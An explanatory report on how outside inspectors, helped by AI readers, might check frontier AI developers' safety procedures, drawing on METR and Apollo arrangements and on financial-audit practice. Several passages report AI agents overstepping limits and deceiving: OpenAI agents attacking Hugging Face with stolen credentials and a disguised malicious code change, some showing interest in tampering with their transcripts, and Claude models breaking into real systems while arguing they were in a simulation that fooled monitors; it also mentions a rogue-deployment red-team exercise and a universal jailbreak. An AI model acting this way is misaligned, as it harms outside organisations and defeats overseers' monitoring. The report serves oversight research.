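Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy in February 2026, dropping its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but his account gives inspectors a reason to look at the assessments behind a "below the threshold" verdict, including any earlier drafts that reached a different verdict.

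### What METR saw at four developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had more access than the public. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. The participants were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

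METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after each company had approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The exercise covered a company's practices as a whole, and METR intends to repeat it periodically instead of waiting for a new release, which makes it better suited to models in internal use. But information that a company supplies about its own monitoring is the company's own account. METR could test the models itself, but it would need logs or messages to check a description of how staff use them.

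The report also drew on a three-week exercise inside Anthropic, in which a red-teamer was told to imagine that he was a malicious version of Claude and find a way to start a "rogue deployment", where an AI would run inside the company without its staff noticing. An exercise like this can expose weaknesses in a company's defences at the time, but it can't show whether staff had followed their procedures in the preceding months, because the red-teamer had no reason to reconstruct who had approved what.

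From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried out a similar arrangement at OpenAI, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Each organisation sent one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that never left the building.

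OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers of the summary therefore could not judge how much was missing.

### The agreements of 16 November 2026

On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for what it calls embedded assessments. The assessors will get some of the access its own researchers have. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's outline of the work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at greater length from the terms OpenAI and Apollo Research published.

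| Assessor | What it will examine | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, behaviour that monitors flagged |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward); a second assessment, of monitoring, is agreed in preliminary form | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, monitoring records |
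| Transluce | Gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training | OpenAI's own evaluations |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internal workings of models |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

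OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer trial. The Russian technology site The Geek reports in *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* that OpenAI can also limit what Apollo sees in the first place, for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. Apollo can tell readers that something was redacted, but it can't tell them about a file it never knew existed.

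Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. If OpenAI won't attest to this, Apollo can't publish the claim unless it finds the gap in the monitoring records. It can still report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

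The rule has some merit, since an engineer can misremember and one remark is weak evidence. But it makes access to records much more important. The team's Slack messages from August would be the obvious way to confirm the engineer's story, but the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack.

### "Employee-like access"

The assessors' lack of access to Slack was one of the main complaints about the programme. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

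Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx argued that conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. These rules probably discourage the employees inspectors most want to hear from, since a worried engineer can't raise a problem without the company finding out.

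OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. Its caution is partly commercial, since AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, as CNA noted in its report on the summer trial.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, partly because no one had forced OpenAI to make them, and considered all four organisations credible. But he concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which are less demanding than that promise.

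### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing some with an outside AI safety organisation. The reports did not identify the organisation or the information, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

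Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

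Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reported that the three researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

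OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and repeated the company's commitment to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full note, which does not specify the breach.

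The public can't tell who is right. The messages between the researchers and METR and the written policy at the time would probably settle much of the dispute, though not the motive for the dismissals. Either way, the case is likely to make other employees more careful. Wang wrote that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If staff agree, inspectors will learn less from interviews and will have to rely more on records.

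### What each level of access would support

An audit report is easier to interpret if it states how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, as in the best current assessments | Mainly what a particular system does |
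| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with some trust still required |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | A similar judgement across more of the company, with greater confidence |
| AAL-4 | The fewest assumptions | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

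The invented Heron release, in which a committee approved one checkpoint and the company released another, shows how the levels differ. An auditor at AAL-1 might test the checkpoint that the developer provided and report, correctly, that it resisted every attack. An auditor at AAL-2 could ask for the approval papers and the deployment log, and would probably notice that they referred to different checkpoints. That auditor might still be fooled if the developer had altered the log to hide the switch, a possibility that an auditor could rule out only at AAL-4.

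OpenAI's November agreements resemble AAL-2 in depth but not in scope. They give assessors access to unreleased checkpoints, source code and monitoring records, which goes well beyond what a company publishes. Each assessor has a narrow assignment, but AAL-2 calls for a view of the whole company. The four assessors could cover more of the company by pooling their findings, but only if their agreements let them share confidential material with one another.

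Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for a company to share directly with auditors. This resembles the idea of an AI reader. It might ease the dispute over Slack, because an AI could search the messages for answers to an agreed set of questions without showing the rest to the assessors. The assessors would then depend on the AI's accuracy and on the company not having tampered with the AI or the messages.

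### Testing models and testing procedures

Most outside work so far has tested models. According to OpenAI's account of its external testing, the company has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged assessments of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, in an assessment listed in its *Scheming research*. Testers can assess what a model can or will do without seeing internal records such as approval tickets.

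Two government bodies also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. The UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking the model and developed a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's hacking ability and used it to find new software bugs. According to OpenAI's description of this work, neither body examined whether the company had put the disputed misalignment safeguards in place. A nonprofit assessed compliance instead, by reading the system card.

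The November agreements come somewhat closer to checking procedures. METR plans to assess monitoring, a safeguard that OpenAI operates, and Apollo will look at records of how staff intervened in training. But none of the four assignments, as OpenAI has described them, is to check whether a safety committee approved a release in time or who had access to the weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more direct promise in September, when he said that the company would let evaluators such as METR verify that it follows its safety commitments, The Free Press Journal reported.

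One of the four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Apollo can't confirm this by testing a model in a laboratory, because the claim concerns what models have already done across the company. The evidence is in the logs of that use, and six people are unlikely to review them all in four months unless an AI does much of the reading.

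## How accurately can AI read a company's records?

The best evidence so far comes from two large searches in the summer of 2026, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The AI readers covered more material than any human team could have, and were fairly good at finding a specific event when told what to look for. They were much worse at judging what the event meant. The evidence is still thin, because neither search audited safety procedures or measured a full error rate.

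Recall and precision measure how accurately an AI finds violations in a company's records. Recall is the share of real violations that the AI finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real violations. Low precision wastes the inspector's time, but low recall is more dangerous because a missed violation looks the same as compliance.

### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the closest thing to a real test, an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

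OpenAI agreed to seven questions about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It therefore tested how well AI can read records, but those records mostly showed how AI agents behaved, not whether staff had followed a procedure.

About 1,200 agents had been writing to an unauthorised message board. It held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Reassembling the fragments reduced the entries to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

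Three people could not read this in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often managed teams of other agents. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, sorted the messages by topic, rebuilt the order of events and picked out passages for the humans to read. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

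### Tasks with a checkable answer

The analysis agents did best when a task had one right answer. To check whether their set of transcripts was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and had an agent look for the exact action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages, identified only a likely author for six, and failed completely on one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample's best estimate is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 95%.

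An earlier attempt had gone less well. During the second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, and an agent tried to trace 15 messages about the attack. It identified who wrote three of them. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and identified who wrote six. The sample is small, but the agent missed at least half of the messages that could be traced, which made the transcripts look less complete than they were. For the later test, the investigators told the agent to search exhaustively and to try other methods if it failed at first.

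The investigators could also check how accurately AI worked out when things happened. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so an agent wrote a program to collect the times that appeared in them and estimate the rest. The investigators tested the program by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, stretches of transcript with many known times counted for more in the test, and the worst error was about nine hours. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and their own figures were at most a few minutes out.

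An inspector checking that an approval came before a release could usually tolerate an error of a few minutes, but a nine-hour error could reverse the order of the two events. An AI that estimates times therefore needs to mark which ones are estimates.

### Tasks that needed judgement

The analysis agents made worse mistakes on open-ended work. One left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that searched all the transcripts for anything interesting found some good examples, but it also made many claims that proved unfounded when checked.

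Even a simple count could depend on how the reader interpreted the question. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the figure at around 50%. If an inspector asked how many employees had "raised concerns" about a release, the counts could vary in the same way, because one reader might include a sarcastic remark and another might include only formal objections.

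The most worrying weakness was credulity. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). This matters a great deal for a safety audit because company records contain many justifications written by the people whose actions are being checked, and an AI that accepts plausible explanations adds little information beyond the records themselves.

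The investigators could check only some of the results by hand. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and did not always put the important findings first. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that doing the work without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Both comparisons seem like fair ways to judge the AI's work.

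The investigators also had reason to doubt GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis because it was one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), but he doubts that this will remain true of future models.

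### Anthropic's search of its own evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached before publication had not noticed the intrusions.

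In a later assessment, Anthropic said the review had relied on "an agentic search", meaning that AI agents did much of the searching. It did not say how much of the material people also read. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August, while collecting files to share with METR for an outside investigation, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

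Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and the people who designed this scan already knew what the four looked like. Claude also saw only what the first scan picked out, so it could not find an incident that left no trace that scan could recognise.

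Finding an incident was also easier than interpreting it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote. It also tested new AI monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards. These would have missed the incident that most worried Anthropic, because they accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

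### A check that found nothing

Anthropic also checked a representative sample of its models' training data and rewards (the signals that reinforce behaviour during training) against its Constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. In its October 2026 roadmap update, Anthropic reported that the check had found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching. A recent repeat on another sample flagged nothing. Anthropic no longer runs the check routinely and has retired the goal it belonged to.

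The update does not specify whether people or AI did the reading, or how large the samples were, so the result is hard to interpret. The training data may have been in good order, or the reader may have been unable to recognise a subtle conflict with the Constitution. Stopping a redundant check is reasonable if the check works. Anthropic could have tested the check by adding examples with known problems to the sample and counting how many the reader caught.

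### How far a clean sample goes

Auditors have long taken samples instead of reading every record. Suppose a developer's staff made 10,000 requests to access model weights in a year, and each one needed approval from two people. If 5% of the requests broke this rule, the chance of finding no violations in a random sample of 59 would be 0.95^59, or about 4.9%. An auditor who finds no violations in such a sample can therefore have 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the requests broke the rule. Lowering that limit to 1% takes a sample of 299 with no violations, because 0.99^299 is also just under 5%.

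Sampling works well for ordinary clerical errors but is poorly suited to weight security, where a thief may need only one unauthorised copy. Even if 299 sampled requests are clean, almost 100 of the 10,000 could have broken the rule.

An AI reader could examine all 10,000, which would remove the risk of an unlucky sample but not the risk of misreading. The calculation for 59 requests assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. A reader that recognises only half of them would have to find no violations in 119 requests to support the same conclusion. Even if it read everything, it would miss about half of the violations.

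The calculation also overstates how reliable an AI reader is, because it treats misreadings as independent. A model that misunderstands a certain kind of ticket will probably misunderstand every ticket of that kind, so reading more of them won't help.

### When violations are rare

Now suppose that 10 of the 10,000 requests broke the rule, and that an AI reader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean requests. It flags nine of the 10 violations and misses one. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 clean requests, so only about 8% of the roughly 109 alerts the inspector receives are real.

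A human could check 109 alerts in about 27 hours, at 15 minutes each. But false alarms increase with the number of records, while violations may stay just as rare. In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in. A reader with a 1% false-alarm rate would have raised about 1,410 false alarms on those runs, so fewer than one alert in 200 would have been real.

A second reader can help, depending on how the inspector combines the two readers' findings. The table assumes that both readers have the accuracy described above and make mistakes independently.

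| Rule for raising an alert | Violations flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader flags the request | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| Both readers flag it | About 8 | About 1 | 89% |
| Either reader flags it | Almost 10 | About 199 | 5% |

Requiring both readers to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses one more violation. Accepting an alert from either reader catches almost every violation but doubles the human's work. Inspectors looking for stolen weights would probably accept an alert from either reader, while those checking whether staff filled in a form on time might require both to agree.

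The weak point is the assumption that the agents make mistakes independently. When Wijk and colleagues had another analysis agent review the malicious code change, it was more lenient than the first. It suggested that the first agent may have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Two copies of one model can easily make the same mistake when they read the same excuses. Using models from different companies might help, although they could also share some tendencies.

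Changing what the second reader sees may do more. Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during its incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. In an audit, the second reader could get the access log and the rule first, and only afterwards the engineer's note on why the access was acceptable. This would also help somewhat with a harder version of the problem, in which someone plants text to mislead the reader.

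### Citations and human follow-up

An AI reader should quote and cite the exact record behind each finding, so that a simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear where the AI says they do. This would catch invented evidence, such as the imaginary differences between the two sets of transcripts, but not bad interpretations. The analysis agent could have quoted the description of the malicious code change accurately and still misled its readers, because the description itself was deceptive.

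Citations also work badly for missing records, because an AI reader that reports "no approval exists" has nothing to quote. It can only list the places it searched and the terms it used, so that someone else can check for gaps in the search. Such a list might have revealed Anthropic's missing transcripts sooner.

Human reviewers who look only at what the AI flags will also miss the violations it fails to flag. The METR investigators mostly read transcript passages that an analysis agent had picked out, though they also read some chosen at random. Random reading is good for finding common errors but is likely to miss rare ones. In the example of the access requests, one violation is among the roughly 9,890 requests that the AI passed as clean, and a human who reads 299 of them at random has about a 3% chance of seeing it.

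Planting known violations would measure recall much more efficiently. The inspector could copy the records, insert realistic violations, such as an approval by someone who had already left the company, and count how many the AI finds. If the AI found all 59 of 59 planted violations, the inspector could be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of similar violations. The test wouldn't measure how well the AI finds violations that the inspector didn't think of.

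### Better models or more access?

Some of these errors should become less common as models improve. The analysis agent that left data out of a chart had access to it, and a careful person with the same files would probably have included it. Changing the investigators' instructions was enough to improve results somewhat. Models may also become less credulous, but this is less certain, because a model that reasons better can also come up with better excuses for what it reads.

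It is harder to judge whether AI would avoid errors caused by missing context. For much of the investigation, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" on the message board meant a phase of a project. On their third visit, they learned it was an agent's name and usually referred to one of the main organisers. AI companies have plenty of jargon like this. A model that had read enough of a company's messages could work out much of it, but asking an employee would often be quicker. The METR investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

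Single messages often made no sense alone, so the investigators had AI build a database that linked each important message to the agents that wrote and read it. The database contained about 110,000 messages, although the board had held just over 70,000 messages and files. The investigators suspect that the AI counted many messages that agents had tried and failed to post. A reader of safety records could make the same mistake by counting an abandoned red-team test as completed. To avoid this, the reader needs access to records of both the attempt and the result so that they can compare them.

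Better reading cannot make up for missing records. The 285 transcripts from the first two visits contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators found the gap by comparing the transcripts with the message board, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. They still could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model behind the attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that developers give evaluators any further information they request or explain their specific reason for refusing.

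More time would also help. METR's agreement to investigate the incidents at Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

Even experts with good access sometimes can't agree on what the records mean. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a large amount of confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. An AI reading such records should set out the competing interpretations so that the inspector can see that the question is unresolved.

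## How do financial auditors test a process, and what do they miss?

Financial auditors already do the job proposed for an AI reader, which is to decide, largely from a company's own records, whether its staff followed a procedure. The closest match to a safety audit is the audit of internal controls under section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, managers of US public companies must assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The auditor can find a serious weakness in the controls even if the accounts are correct.

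### Following one payment

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these auditors. Under its auditing standard *AS 2201*, they begin with what could go wrong and spend most of their effort where the risk is highest. Suppose a manufacturer is at risk of paying for goods it never received. To prevent this, its software blocks a payment unless the invoice matches an order and a delivery note, and a manager has to approve any payment above $50,000.

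The auditor usually follows one transaction, such as an $80,000 invoice, from the order to the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step she asks employees what the procedure requires. A clerk might mention a step that isn't in the company's written procedure, such as entering one supplier's deliveries himself because the software often rejects its invoices.

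The auditor then tests the control's design. The design would be flawed if the same clerk could add a supplier, place an order and record a delivery, because he could invent all three. If the design is sound, she tests whether the control works in practice, for example by taking payments from different months and looking for the matching documents and the approval. A control can still count as effective if she finds a few exceptions. She needs more evidence to conclude that a control works than to conclude that it doesn't.

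The auditor's opinion on controls applies to a single date, the end of the company's financial year. If the company replaced a bad control in October and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor can ignore the old one when forming that opinion. She has to consider the old control only if she wants to rely on it when she audits the year's accounts. A safety inspector should not copy the year-end opinion for the security of model weights, which has to hold all year.

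Two other rules would be worth copying. Auditors vary their tests from year to year so the company can't predict them. If a company restricts the scope of the work, the auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is more lenient, since OpenAI can limit what Apollo sees and Apollo can still publish its conclusions.

### Asking, observing, inspecting and re-performing

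The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually provide. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, each with an equivalent for red-teaming.

| Test | Payment control | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Ask the manager how she approves payments | Ask the testers what they did |
| Observing | Watch her approve one | Sit in on a testing session |
| Inspecting | Read the invoice, delivery note and approval | Read the transcripts and compute logs |
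| Re-performing | Match the documents again independently | Repeat the attacks on the same checkpoint |

Asking is never enough by itself. Observing shows only what happens at that moment, and people may be more careful when an auditor is watching.

An AI reader would mostly inspect records. It could also re-perform some of the work, such as recalculating a reported success rate from the transcripts. With access to the tested checkpoint, it could send the saved prompts again. The answers would probably differ somewhat, because language model output is usually partly random. But if the model refused 98% of the attacks in the report and only 60% in the repeat test, the developer would have to explain the difference.

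### Which evidence deserves more weight

The PCAOB also gives auditors some general rules about the reliability of evidence:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that reaches her indirectly.
- An original document is more reliable than a copy or a scan.
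- Information from the company is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it.

A developer's chat messages and tickets do badly on this ranking, especially if the developer exports them for the inspector. Auditors are not allowed to make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same type, and an AI reader likewise gains more from a second, separately controlled source than from another million messages.

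Auditors can't take a company's data on trust. Suppose the manufacturer provides a spreadsheet of every payment above $50,000. Before relying on it, the auditor must test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. Otherwise she could check 40 payments and find nothing wrong because somebody had removed the suspect ones from the list. She must also check that the data are detailed enough for her purpose. Auditors often do this work poorly. PCAOB staff linked 17% of the deficiencies from the 2021 and 2022 inspections to poor testing of company data or of the controls over them. An auditor would need to run the same checks on an AI developer's list of requests to access model weights.

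A newer rule covers electronic documents that come from outside the company but reach the auditor through it, such as a bank statement that the finance department forwards as a PDF. The auditor must understand where the document came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

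To avoid relying on the company, auditors usually ask for a confirmation, which is a written answer sent directly to them by a third party such as a bank. Under a separate US standard, AS 2310, the auditor must send the request and receive the reply herself so that the company can't intercept either. This matters because auditors don't have to be experts in spotting forgeries. They have to do more work if something suggests a document is false, but a good forgery may give them no reason to.

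### How much testing is enough

Auditors use a simple model to decide how much to test:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a company's accounts contain a material error (one large enough to matter to investors) and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise if there were no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or correct the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it.

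Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. She puts inherent risk at 80% because the transactions are complicated, and control risk at 25% because the controls did well in her tests. She can then tolerate a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.25), or 25%. If she had found that the controls didn't work at all, control risk would be 100% and she could tolerate a detection risk of only 6.25%, so she would need larger samples or stronger evidence.

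The percentages are judgements, and many auditors just use "high" and "low". A safety inspector can still use the model to divide her time sensibly, testing most where a failure is likely and the developer's controls are weak.

The audit risk model works badly when senior managers are dishonest. They have a motive to falsify the accounts, they can override the controls, and they can forge what the auditor sees. If she examines only good forgeries, detection risk is close to 100% however many she examines. In the example, audit risk would be 0.8 × 1 × 1, or 80%, although she might still calculate it as 5%.

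### How often audits fall short

The PCAOB inspects auditors' work and publishes the results. People usually quote the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough appropriate evidence to support the opinion. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates, from inspections of 780 audits at 143 firms.

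| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 public clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer public clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

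These rates don't show what share of all audits are deficient, because the PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects for their apparent risk and only some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). It also examines only parts of each audit. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, cautions that results may not be comparable from year to year and that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. A well-documented audit can also miss a fraud.

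Nobody has yet explained the improvement at the Big Four. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then to 5%, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is sceptical. The combined rate fell to 8%, but if the trend since 2022 had continued, it would have been about 17%, or 14% without the 2022 figure. The commentary puts the odds that chance alone produced the fall at 1 in 14,000. An AI model did that calculation and the writer checked it.

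Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. The four inspection reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, while a year earlier all four had the same date. The CLS Blue Sky Blog writer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits this is speculation. The law keeps the draft reports secret, so outsiders can't check. According to Jha, the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still working out what had caused the results.

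Other inspection results are less encouraging. PCAOB staff found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). An international survey of audit regulators found problems in slightly more listed-company audits than the year before, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

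### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases that its members have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds by people against their own employers. Tips were the first sign in 43% of cases, and external audits in only 2%. Internal audits were the first sign in 15%, reviews by managers in 13% and automated monitoring of transactions or data in 3%.

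The sample doesn't show that external auditors miss 98% of frauds. It leaves out every fraud that nobody discovered, and an auditor can't be the first to detect a fraud that an employee has already reported. Most of the cases also weren't the kind that external auditors mainly look for. About 90% involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000, which wouldn't be material at a large company, so an external auditor there could do her job perfectly and never look at a theft of that size.

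The figures are better evidence of how much insiders matter. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers and other outsiders who dealt with the company. Insiders can know that a document is false even when it looks genuine. Fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of the cases and false electronic ones in 28%. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment.

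An inspector of AI developers should therefore want staff to be able to contact her privately. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI does nearly the opposite for employees who aren't on the company's approved list.

### Copied papers at BF Borgers

BF Borgers, a Colorado firm, audited hundreds of small public companies. In May 2024, the SEC accused the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, of a "massive fraud" affecting more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. In its order, the SEC found that at least three-quarters of the filings with the firm's work from that period relied on audits or reviews that didn't meet PCAOB standards.

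Auditors keep files called working papers, which are supposed to show what they tested and found. Borgers had staff copy the papers from a client's previous audit, change the dates and present them as the current year's work. The team should have held planning meetings to discuss the client's business and its risks, but the papers regularly described meetings that never took place. They also falsely recorded that Borgers and a second reviewer had approved the work.

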